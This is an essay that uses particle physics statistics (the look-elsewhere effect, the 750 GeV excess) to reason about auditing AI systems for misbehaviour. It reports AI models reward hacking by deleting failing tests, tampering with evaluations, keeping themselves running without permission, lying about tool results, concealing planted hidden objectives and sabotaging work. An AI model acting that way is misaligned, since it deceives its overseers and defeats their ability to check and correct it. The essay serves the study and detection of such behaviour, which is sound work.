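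A program called GAME showed how easily this happened. It hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to try it picked out two plots as significant, both simulated, and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

Five sigma may not be strict enough for today's widest searches. Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, considered the 28 kinds of pair that can be made from ordinary jets, jets from bottom quarks, electrons, muons and photons, counting leptons of different charge separately. They simulated a background-only mass plot for each pair. A 5-sigma bump in any of the 28 plots had a global significance of only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma, which fell to about 1.5 sigma with 280 plots. They treated the plots as independent, so these figures are pessimistic. They also note that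 ATLAS and CMS have reported no bumps of 4.5 sigma or more, although chance should probably have produced some by now. Correlations between the plots may be one reason.

Counting the signals a search has tried is harder still when physicists use machine learning. A traditional search compares the data with a bump of fixed shape, one mass at a time. A flexible neural network trained on the data can adapt to a random clump of any shape, anywhere, and will then find that clump when it scores the same data. It has in effect tried an enormous number of signals that nobody listed. The number depends on how much fine detail the network can pick up, which physicists don't set directly because it results from the network's design and training. The Gross–Vitells shortcut generally doesn't work for such networks, and the gold standard would require retraining the network on every simulated data set.

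Physicists can restrict the network so that it learns only coarse features, but it may then miss a narrow signal. They can also train it on one part of the data and use it to score another. If they try several networks on the same data and report only the strongest result, they have to correct for the number of networks they tried.

### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons with a combined mass near 750 GeV than expected. The initial local significances were 3.6 sigma at ATLAS and 2.6 sigma at CMS. Strumia (2016), in *The γγ resonance at 750 GeV*, counted 10 papers about the excess by 16 December, 101 by Christmas Day and 263 by the start of March. An early one, *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), combined the two results and called them "strong evidence for new physics".

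The experiments were more careful and corrected for how widely they had searched. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), ATLAS reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma but a global significance of only 2.1. Chance would produce an excess that large at that particular mass and width in about one in 20,000 experiments, but would produce one somewhere in the search in about one in 56. In *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), CMS reported 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 after its correction, and said that it needed more data.

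The physicist Adam Falkowski explained in *After the hangover* (2016) that physicists cannot easily combine global significances from separate data sets, and that much of the excitement came from the agreement between the two experiments. Together, their data had a local significance of 4.4 sigma. ATLAS's global figure was too pessimistic because it left out this agreement, but it was also too optimistic in allowing only for other places in the photon-pair search and not for the many other measurements at the LHC.

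The background estimate was also in dispute. *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2016) argued that the curve ATLAS had used to describe ordinary photon pairs fitted the data well at low masses but was too low around 750 GeV. With a more flexible curve, the local significance dropped from 3.9 to 2 sigma. Falkowski still thought a random fluctuation was the most likely explanation.

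By August 2016 the experiments had nearly four times as much new data. If the particle had been real and as strong as it first looked, its significance should have roughly doubled. But ATLAS found no significant excess near 750 GeV in the 2016 data (*Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, 2016), and neither did CMS. CMS did find a new bump at 620 GeV with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma, but this fell below 1 sigma after correction (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016).

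By then theorists had written some 500 papers about the 750 GeV particle. *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) quotes Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, as saying that "theorists should have known better". But Dorigo also said that the bump resembled the first hint of the Higgs boson in photon pairs in 2011, which turned out to be real. Nobody could have told the two apart without more data. Falkowski thought the theorists' reaction was proportionate after 30 years of waiting for a clue. The false alarm took up some months of their work, but it probably did little lasting harm because neither experiment had claimed a discovery.

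### False alarms from AI auditors

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, each scored on several dozen dimensions. Suppose there were 40 dimensions, and the AI judge wrongly gave an alarming score once in every thousand scores. The audit would then produce about 160 false alarms even if nothing were wrong with the system.

Nobody seems to have properly measured the false-alarm rate of a full audit. The closest attempt is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an automated auditor at Anthropic correctly identified three systems that had been trained to sabotage the company without hiding it, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. This is encouraging about overt sabotage, but two harmless systems are far too few to establish the rate. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean results, no false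 alarms in two tries is compatible with a rate as high as 78%.

Narrower tools have better false-alarm statistics. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether each step an AI agent takes fits the user's request. On 100 records of agents that nobody had attacked, it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. It also flagged 25 steps that people agreed were real departures from the user's request, so about a third of its flags were false.

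That proportion would be much worse if real departures were rarer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 steps are bad and the tool catches all 10. At the same error rate, it would also flag about 350 legitimate steps, so 97% of its flags would be false. A very dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare, so testers looking for one should expect nearly all their alarms to be false unless the judge is extremely accurate.

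Measured error rates also depend on the harmless material that researchers use. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) re-examined its own tests of detectors that look for malicious instructions in what an AI agent reads. In those tests, the detectors raised two or three times as many false alarms on harmless text from one of the agent's tools as on harmless text from its user. But the researchers had pasted users' search queries into the tool results, where they looked out of place. The difference did not hold for passages that naturally occur in tool results. In a more natural version of another test, a language model's false-positive rate fell from 25% to 12%, while a different detector's rate fell only from 66% to 63%.

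People may also disagree about which alarms are false. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five AI models look for faults in tests of AI agents and compared their findings with those of experts. In one test, the official solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this as a serious problem, but the experts had not marked it, so it counted as a false alarm even though the models were arguably right.

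An alarm can also be accurate but make the danger look greater than it is. In automated audits for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one system tampered with its own evaluation at a rate of 10%. The transcripts showed that it read a protected answer key only after working out the answers, and did not change what it submitted. Its 30% rate for another behaviour, keeping itself running without permission, came entirely from one scenario. Sessions that share a scenario are correlated, much like ATLAS's classes, so a cluster of alarms from one scenario is weak evidence of a general problem.

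Fresh sessions help testers rule out chance findings, but not mistakes the judge makes repeatedly. If the judge misreads a common joke as a threat, it will probably do so again in the next 200 sessions. Physicists have the same problem with a flawed background estimate, which more data will not correct. To catch such errors, testers need a person or a different kind of judge to read the transcripts.

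The physicists' corrections are also hard to apply, because nobody can count the oddities an auditor might report. An auditor that decides what is odd after reading the transcripts resembles the flexible neural network that can find a clump of any shape. OpenAI's calculation caps the new kinds of misbehaviour at ten, but this limits the number of real misbehaviours an audit could miss, not the number of harmless behaviours that could look alarming. ATLAS reran its whole search on pure background, but testers could do the same only with a system they know to be harmless.

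Testers could do something similar if they only want to know whether a new system differs from an old one. Grosso and colleagues describe a permutation test. Testers would run both systems through the same scenarios, score every transcript and note the largest difference on any dimension. They would then shuffle the labels showing which transcript came from which system, find the largest difference again, and repeat this thousands of times. If the shuffled data rarely produced a difference as large as the original one, the original difference would probably not be due to chance. The test allows for every dimension and the correlations between them without anyone counting them. But it would not reveal a fault that both systems share.

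### What each kind of mistake costs

Physicists require 5 sigma for a discovery but only 95% confidence for an exclusion because they consider a false discovery much more harmful than a false exclusion. Grosso and colleagues call a false discovery "scientifically catastrophic", since other physicists would reorganise their work around a particle that does not exist. If physicists wrongly exclude a particle, somebody can still find it later.

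Grosso and colleagues want an even stricter discovery rule, which would require a global significance of 5 sigma. CMS's 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson would not have met this standard on its own. Its local significance was 5.0 sigma, and it would have needed about 5.5 to allow for the range of masses searched.

In AI testing the costs may be the other way round. A false alarm might delay a release by a few weeks, while a missed danger might lead to a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed danger costs M, and the probability that the danger is real is q. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile if q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means

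q > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, developers should act once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a threat. A physicist who claimed discoveries that each had a 0.1% chance of being real would be wrong almost every time.

Testers who rule out a long list of threats need more than 95% confidence on each. Physicists don't need to make this correction when they exclude a particle at many masses, because the particle has only one mass and they can wrongly exclude it only there. But an AI system can have many dangerous capabilities at once. Suppose it has 20, each just strong enough that a test would miss it 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 64%.

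The argument for a low alarm threshold assumes, however, that somebody will look into every alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can read 50 flagged transcripts properly. With a high threshold, the audit flags 50 transcripts and has a 60% chance of including the one that matters. With a low threshold, it flags 1,000 and has a 95% chance of including that transcript, but if the team picks 50 at random, it has less than a 5% chance of reading the right one. The low threshold helps only if the team can rank the flags well or hire more readers.

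Constant false alarms also make people trust alarms less. Dorigo explained physicists' high standards partly by saying that "you have seen so many fluctuations go away". This scepticism does physicists little harm, because a real particle will still be there next year. Staff at an AI company who have seen 97 out of 100 alarms prove false may be just as sceptical of the next one, and managers facing a release date will have an excuse to ignore it.

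Testers can ease this conflict by deciding what share of their leads may be false, rather than trying to avoid any false leads. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search of 50 classes in which 10 contained a real signal. With the Bonferroni correction, the search found 3.4 of the 10 on average and had a 4% chance of raising at least one false lead. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each rank, it found 4.9 on average. The chance of at least one false lead rose to 22%, but on average only 4% of the leads were false. AI testers rarely have reliable p-values to rank, but they can record how many of their follow-up tests confirm a lead and adjust the threshold accordingly.

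The threshold can also depend on the response it triggers. Grosso and colleagues suggest a global significance of 3 sigma for following up an anomaly and 5 sigma for claiming a discovery, because following up a false alarm does little harm. A developer could likewise have someone read a transcript on the slightest suspicion, restrict the system's access to important computers on somewhat stronger evidence, and postpone a release only when the suspected harm is severe or new sessions have confirmed the behaviour.

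## How much theory an open-ended search still needs

The Standard Model predicts what collisions should produce if there is no new physics, so ATLAS could calculate how often chance alone would raise a false alarm. People who test AI systems have no such theory. How much this matters depends on what theory does for an open-ended search. Philosophers of science have argued about this question since the 1990s, usually under the name "exploratory experimentation".

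### Experiments without a theory to test

The historian of science Friedrich Steinle argued in 1997 that many experiments are not designed to test a theory, contrary to what philosophers had long assumed. One of his examples is André-Marie Ampère, who studied how an electric current deflects a magnetic needle before anyone had a theory of electromagnetism. *A case study in experimental exploration* (Karaca, 2016) describes how Ampère changed the battery's strength and polarity, tried needles of different lengths and materials, and above all moved the needle to different places around the wire. He wanted to find out which of these affected the needle and to state a rule.

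In Steinle's account, a theory-driven experiment is much narrower than an exploratory one. Scientists know what effect they are looking for and build instruments to detect it, so they are unlikely to notice anything else. An exploratory experiment needs equipment that can be rearranged freely and can register unexpected results. Mättig (2022) notes in *Classifying exploratory experimentation* that Steinle later corrected the impression, which some readers had taken from this account, that exploration involves no theory at all.

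Karaca finds this kind of exploration even at the LHC, which seems a poor place for it because physicists can't move the ATLAS detector around like a needle and built it largely to test predictions. Karaca locates the exploration in the trigger, which selects the collisions to save. In the LHC's early years, the trigger cut about 40 million potential events a second to about 200, or five in a million, and discarded the rest permanently.

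Physicists took most of the selection rules from theories. The Higgs boson can decay into two photons, for example, so one rule saves events with at least two isolated photons above 20 GeV. Another saves events with a jet and missing energy, which supersymmetry predicts. But a few rules aren't based on a particular theory, such as the one that saves any event with a total transverse energy above 1000 GeV. Physicists also save a small sample of low-energy events, in case they contain something unexpected.

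Karaca calls a procedure exploratory if it widens the range of results an experiment can produce. The ATLAS trigger qualifies because physicists made its rules as varied as they could, so that the saved data would serve every aim of the experiment, including the search for things nobody had predicted. They relied on theories to write the rules, but an event that passes because it might contain a Higgs boson might also contain something else.

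### The same tools with different aims

Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, object that Karaca's definition covers too much. Raising the beam energy or running the collider for longer also widens the range of possible results. They argue that no procedure is exploratory in itself. ATlAS physicists looking for a bump in the masses of pairs of jets, with no specific particle in mind, follow much the same procedure as when they looked for the Higgs boson in pairs of photons.

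Beauchemin and Staley also find that physicists commonly use theories of new particles in general searches. Theories help them decide which kinds of event to examine, which keeps the look-elsewhere effect under control. If a search finds nothing, physicists often use the result to set limits on named theories. They also design general searches to cover what the targeted ones leave out. Beauchemin and Staley describe these uses of theory as helpful rather than unavoidable.

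In their view, the two kinds of search differ in which mistake investigators most want to avoid. Physicists guard mainly against claiming a false discovery in a targeted search, but worry more about missing a real one in a general search. For a general search, they therefore choose events partly by what the instruments do well, such as where the trigger is efficient or the energy measurement is precise, instead of tuning the selection to one theory.

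After a targeted search, physicists have to argue that they got the best sensitivity they could to the named particle, while after a general search they have to argue that they would have found any new signal in the events they examined. They cannot always support the second claim. For instance, the CMS general search missed a simulated heavy W boson at 5 TeV.

Beauchemin and Staley give the same answer to the philosopher Jutta Schickore, who had asked whether exploration produces knowledge or only ideas for later experiments to test. They argue that comparing a prediction with data proves nothing until someone has checked the instruments, the background and the uncertainties. Explorers also make these checks, adapted to their own aims, so their results can count as knowledge. A careful search can therefore be informative even when it finds nothing, though any excess it finds still needs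 to be tested on fresh data.

Their account fits AI testing well. Anthropic built Petri mainly for exploration, but researchers can also use it to measure a behaviour they have already named. Whether an audit is open-ended depends on what the testers want to find out and which mistakes they check for, not on the software.

### Theory about the target and theory about the background

Mättig, a physicist, distinguishes three roles for theory. Background theory covers the known physics and how the instruments work. A motivating theory gives scientists a reason to look somewhere, and a target theory predicts what they will find there. Mättig argues that exploratory experiments at the LHC always have background theory and often have a motivating theory, but never a target theory.

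The 750 GeV excess shows how physicists can use background theory even when they have no idea what they have found. Nobody had predicted a particle like it. Physicists quickly checked whether leptons, jets or missing energy accompanied the photon pairs, because known physics suggested that a new particle might produce these too. They did not check whether the excess followed the tides, since gravity is far too weak to matter at that scale. But background theory is not a perfect guide to what is relevant. Mättig mentions that the moon's pull affected the energy calibration of LEP, the LHC's predecessor, because the accelerator was several kilometres across.

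King uses a similar distinction to define model independence, which comes in degrees. At one end, physicists look for the signal of a single detailed theory. Searches based on simplified models fall in the middle. King calls them "model-agnostic" because they serve many theories at once, though they still have a target. Searches at the far end must have no target model and a well-defined background against which a deviation would show. These general searches therefore rely entirely on theory about the background.

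King admits that an open-ended search still tends to end up relying on theory about the target. Physicists who train an autoencoder to recognise ordinary events have to choose its size, its measure of error and its threshold for an anomaly. They usually make these choices by testing the autoencoder on hypothetical particles that theorists have already described. Autoencoders tuned this way generally do better than those tuned on ordinary events alone, but physicists cannot test them on a signal that nobody has imagined.

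King replies that networks have also flagged kinds of signal that their designers had not tuned them on. But the evidence is mixed. In a contest called Dark Machines, researchers tried more than a thousand algorithms on simulated data with various new particles hidden in it. Even among the best algorithms, most gave essentially no improvement for some of the particles.

On King's scale, a test for one dangerous capability has a single target. A Petri audit has many, because its judge scores every transcript on 38 named categories. OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour comes closer to having no target, but its auditors still need some idea of what misbehaviour is. A physicist can flag an event because it is improbable, but an AI auditor that did the same would mostly report conversations that were unusual and harmless. Testers therefore have to give some indication of what counts as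 bad, which they do in the seed instructions, the judge's scoring guide and the prompts for automated graders.

### What happens when an auditor gets more information

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much an audit's results depend on what the auditor has read. They used Petri to audit coding agents for three behaviours:

- reward hacking, in which the system makes a project's checks report success without doing the work
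- harmful compliance, in which it builds something harmful because the request looks like part of an ordinary task
- sycophancy, in which it endorses a faulty change to the code under pressure from the user

Two AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited both Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the basic version, the auditor received a description of the behaviour and the setting. In a second version, it could also browse the real codebase of a tool for checking database scripts. In a third, it could read transcripts of the audited system taking a related published test, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the test. For nearly every combination, the researchers ran 20 audits of up to 60 turns each. Three other AI systems scored the audit transcripts from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores.

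The extra material had a large effect on reward hacking:

| Auditor | System under test | Description only | With codebase | With transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase clearly lowered the scores when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6, the scores were already so close to the minimum that they could hardly fall. The transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs.

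When Slater and colleagues repeated the audits with only the abstract, they got most of the same increase. They had expected the transcripts to help by showing the auditor how each system tends to behave. The abstract describes coding tasks that are impossible because the instructions conflict with the checks, and gives the example of a system that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The auditor probably used this as a recipe for a scenario. In Mättig's terms, the auditor had received a little target theory, which mattered more than the records of what the system under test had done.

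The effect was also fragile. When the researchers used another team's instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts and abstract no longer raised the scores, although a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. When the three judges also scored those audits with the other team's yes-or-no question, neither effect was statistically significant.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of the extra material for the other two behaviours. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average score for sycophancy from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. They left GPT-5.6 out of the main analysis of harmful compliance because its safeguards blocked the audits unless it had the codebase.

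It is unclear why the codebase reduced reward hacking. It may have tied the auditor to a less suitable scenario, or made the situation realistic enough that the system under test behaved better. The judges rated Grok's reward-hacking audits as more realistic with the codebase, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. A developer would want to know which is right, because the first means the audit got worse and the second means the system is safer in real use than the basic audit suggests.

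The study has only 20 audits in each cell, all about coding, and no human judges. It also covers behaviours the researchers had named, so it does not measure what happens when instructions are vaguer. But a vague instruction leaves more for the auditor to fill in, and the choice of auditor mattered even without extra material. Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before relying on any of them.

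### What could serve as the background for AI

Physicists can estimate a background without deriving it entirely from a fundamental theory. When a collision knocks out a quark, the quark turns into a jet of other particles. The theory of the strong force predicts that jets will form, but nobody can use it to calculate exactly what each jet will contain. Mättig describes how physicists instead measured jets in great detail and built approximate models of them. An early model had three adjustable numbers, and a later one has more than a hundred. Several rival models now fit the data fairly well, and physicists use the differences between them to estimate their uncertainty.

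AI developers are in a similar position. They know the rules a system uses to calculate each word, but they cannot derive its behaviour from them. They could still measure ordinary behaviour and use that as the background. They could also treat disagreement between auditors as a measure of uncertainty, much as physicists do with disagreement between jet models.

#### The previous system

An earlier system is the most convenient background, because its developer already has records of how it behaved. OpenAI's deployment simulation gives some evidence of how well this works. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in real use, Williams and colleagues predicted that their simulation would forecast its rates of misbehaviour better than assuming that each rate would be the same as GPT-5.2's.

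They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p, and the behaviour then appears in K of N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation scored lower, which is better, for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. To see whether luck could explain the difference, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so there was no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

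Three behaviours had most of the influence on the average. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate, used as the plain forecast | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |

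The overall result was sensitive to small changes. In an earlier version of the analysis, the simulation beat the plain forecast for 12 behaviours, with a p-value of 0.20. Williams and colleagues then found that somebody had copied GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 268. The correction greatly improved the plain forecast for that behaviour and erased the simulation's lead.

GPT-5.2's record was a respectable guide to GPT-5.4, mainly because many of the rates had changed little. The plain forecast did better for six of the nine behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The simulation did better for most of the behaviours that changed more, which are the ones testers most need to know about. The comparison does not show that the plain forecast is as good as the simulation, because 20 behaviours are too few to detect a modest difference.

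By the standards of physics, the previous system gives only a rough estimate of the background. More than half of the behaviours changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, while ATLAS had to correct its simulation of ordinary top-quark pairs by less than 15%. The plain forecast also cannot predict new behaviours. For example, GPT-5's record could not have predicted calculator hacking, which OpenAI first saw with GPT-5.1.

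Testers who look only for departures from a forecast will ignore any failures it predicts correctly. If GPT-5.4 had made up facts exactly as often as GPT-5.2, the plain forecast would have been perfect, and these testers would have ignored 268 cases in every 100,000 replies. Small increases can also add up if testers compare each system only with the last one. A behaviour that becomes 1.4 times as common with every release never crosses a threshold of 1.5 times, but after five releases it is more than five times as common.

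#### The developer's published specification

Some developers publish a description of how their systems should behave. Testers who use such a description as the background don't have to accept the faults of earlier systems as normal. A broad rule can also cover behaviour that nobody had in mind when writing it. A rule against deceiving users, for example, would cover calculator hacking without mentioning browsers or calculators.

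But a specification describes what the developer wants, without estimating how often the system will fall short. Testers can use it to decide whether a strange reply is a fault, but not whether the number of strange replies is surprising. The system could also do something harmful that the developer never considered, or that two rules in the specification treat differently. For example, Anthropic's audits found systems trying to expose wrongdoing at fictional companies, and a specification's rules on honesty and discretion might conflict over whether they should. Someone would have to interpret those rules, and an AI judge's own expectations would affect its interpretation.

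#### Ordinary traffic

Testers could instead use a large sample of real conversations to learn how often each kind of reply normally occurs. This is the closest equivalent to physicists correcting a simulation with real events. Earlier conversations seem to stand in reasonably well for new ones. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts, they found that an accurate simulated environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, even with the old conversations.

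However, ordinary traffic changes constantly, and rates of misbehaviour vary from week to week even with the same system. OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new standing instructions, may have caused some of this variation. A tester who compared a new system with one unusual week could easily find a difference that the new system did not cause.

Ordinary traffic also contains the faults that testers are looking for. Physicists choose control regions that should have almost no signal, but nobody can be sure that a sample of conversations is free of misbehaviour. Ordinary traffic is least useful for the most serious threats, because it contains few situations in which a system could do something catastrophic.

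None of these backgrounds does everything the Standard Model does for physicists. The most useful combination is probably to run the old and new systems on the same recent conversations to see what has changed, then judge both sets of replies against the specification. That would avoid treating an old fault as acceptable, but it would still miss faults that both systems share and the specification does not cover.

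### Whether weak theory undermines either kind of search

King's conditions raise serious doubts about open-ended searches of AI systems. If such a search needs a well-defined background and testers don't have one, it is hard to see how they could recognise an anomaly.

This objection is right about what testers can conclude when they find nothing. Physicists can learn a lot from an empty search because they can systematically describe possible departures from the Standard Model. According to Mättig, one common scheme has at least 2,499 terms relevant to the LHC, each with an unknown coefficient that is zero if the Standard Model is complete. Every measurement that agrees with the Standard Model narrows the range for some of these coefficients, even if nobody has a particular new particle in mind. AI testers have no comparable list of the ways a system could depart from normal behaviour,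 so it is much harder to say what a clean audit has ruled out.

The objection is much weaker when testers do find something. Ampère had no background theory of electromagnetism either, but he could still see the needle move. Similarly, Anthropic changed its whistleblowing scenarios one element at a time, and Slater and colleagues gave an auditor a codebase and compared the scores. In each case the unaltered version served as the background, so the researchers could see that the change had made a difference without a theory of normal behaviour. Testers can also recognise that a system sabotaging its user's work is a fault without knowing how rare it is.

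Physicists run targeted searches even for theories they don't much believe in. In a 2018 poll of about 1,500 particle physicists that Mättig helped to conduct, 35% said they had a low commitment to any current theory of new physics. Their exclusions are still sound, because an exclusion is only a claim about what ATLAS would probably have seen if the theory were true. The theory only has to be precise enough to simulate, however unlikely it is. The same reasoning answers an objection that supporters of open-ended search could make, that targeted tests rest on equally poor theory because threat models are partly guesswork.

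Threat models usually lack that precision. Physicists can simulate a top squark and calculate how often their selection would catch it, but testers cannot calculate how often an audit would catch a system prone to reward hacking. In the results from Slater and colleagues, the same system, tested by the same auditor for the same named behaviour, averaged 1.3 or 9.1 depending on what the auditor had read. A developer could have published either number as the result of a targeted test.

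Even so, a search for a named threat is less doubtful than an open-ended one. If a system breaks into a mock network, testers need no theory to conclude that it can break into that network. They can also plant a named behaviour in a system and count how often their test detects it, as Bloom's developers did with ten odd behaviours, which gives at least a rough efficiency for that test. Testers can check an open-ended search this way too, but they can only plant behaviours they have already thought of, and the result may not apply to the unknown behaviour they hope to find.

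However, neither planting behaviours nor any theory of AI can show that a list of threats is complete. A targeted test can be well designed and accurate but still irrelevant to the danger that matters.

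## What each kind of search has found

Neither kind of search at the LHC has confirmed a particle beyond the Standard Model, so physicists who want an example of a real surprise have to look to earlier discoveries.

*Beyond Standard Model Physics* (Bellantoni, 2009) lists several discoveries, including parity violation and the J/ψ particle. Bellantoni argues that physicists should also search without guidance from new theories, because theorists design them partly to "reduce our astonishment".

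Neither of those two surprises came from an open-ended search in the modern sense. Parity is the principle that the laws of physics stay the same in a mirror. In 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked it for the weak force and suggested experiments. Chien-Shiung Wu's team ran one with radioactive cobalt and found that the electrons came out mostly in one direction. The result astonished physicists, but the experiment was a targeted test of whether the weak force obeys parity.

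The J/ψ is a closer case. Two American teams found it in 1974, one by measuring the masses of electron–positron pairs and the other by measuring how often electrons and positrons annihilate at different energies. Both saw a narrow peak that was far too high to be chance. Theorists had already proposed the kind of quark the J/ψ contains, but neither team had set out to find the particle. Still, each team was making one kind of measurement and didn't have to compare hundreds of classes of events with a predicted background.

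Modern general searches have mostly found faults in the predicted background. In the D0 search that Bellantoni reviewed, events with a muon, two jets and missing momentum had an excess of 9.3 sigma, and three other classes had excesses above 4 sigma. Physicists attributed these to errors in simulating the detector, such as misestimating how often a jet looks like a photon. The classes that stood out at D0 did not stand out in similar searches at CDF and H1.

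### Looking for planted behaviour

Physicists can test a search by hiding a known signal in the data, as the organisers of the LHC Olympics did. AI researchers do something similar when they train a system to misbehave in a particular way and ask auditors to discover how.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" with a system they had trained to have an objective related to reward hacking and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who know the answer cannot play again.

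Researchers can run AI auditors on the game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the system, search its training data and examine its internal workings. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The training-data search and the tools for examining the system's workings were essential. Anthropic had developed the auditor on the same game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

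Anthropic also built an auditor that searches more broadly by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify the behaviours.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the systems not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. The combinations produced 56 systems.

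The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each system 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the system's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
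| Chat and a helper that starts the system's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that makes the system write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that gives the system plain text to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, the helper was another AI system that wrote a varied batch of inputs and returned all the results. When the auditor had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor could have asked the system to continue plain text, it never did.

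The auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the system. The easiest systems had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and auditors succeeded on them 51.3% of the time on average across the tools. For systems that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these a naturally misaligned system would resemble.

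Some behaviours were also hard to find because they appeared only in narrow circumstances. One set of systems gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it could only chat with these systems, the auditor rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the helper made such a system write the user's side of a conversation, the system wrote users who said they worked there, and the auditor followed up on this. The auditor then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the systems with the weaker training against confession.

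But auditors often failed even when they had the evidence. Petri's summaries described a system that grew increasingly enthusiastic, which was the planted behaviour, but the auditors mistook it for sycophancy. The summaries also led them to look for dangers such as self-preservation, which the systems did not have. With Petri, the auditor recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone. It recognised a strong concern about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60 with chat alone.

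These success rates are the closest thing auditors have to a measured efficiency. They probably overstate what an auditor would achieve in a real audit, because the auditor in the benchmark knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. All 56 systems had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the auditor would flag a harmless one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that develop naturally.

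Human readers can make up for some of an automated auditor's weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment with three saboteurs and two harmless systems, Treutlein and colleagues found that the automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had produced transcripts of clear sabotage by the other two and scored most of them correctly, but averaging the scores over thousands of transcripts, many with minor faults, hid the evidence. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

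### Naming the behaviour but not the trigger

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for auditors who suspect a particular behaviour but don't know what triggers it. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and briefly trains the system on them, changing only a small, random share of its adjustable numbers. A system that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly.

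A judge scores how strongly the system shows the behaviour after this limited training, and again after training with no limit on which numbers can change. The measure is

R = score after limited training / score after full training

If R is close to 1, a small change was enough to bring out the behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour was already there. The auditor needs to compare the result with those for other systems or behaviours, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. The useful range for the share of numbers was roughly 3% to 25%. If the share is too small, no system learns anything, and if it is too large, every system learns the behaviour.

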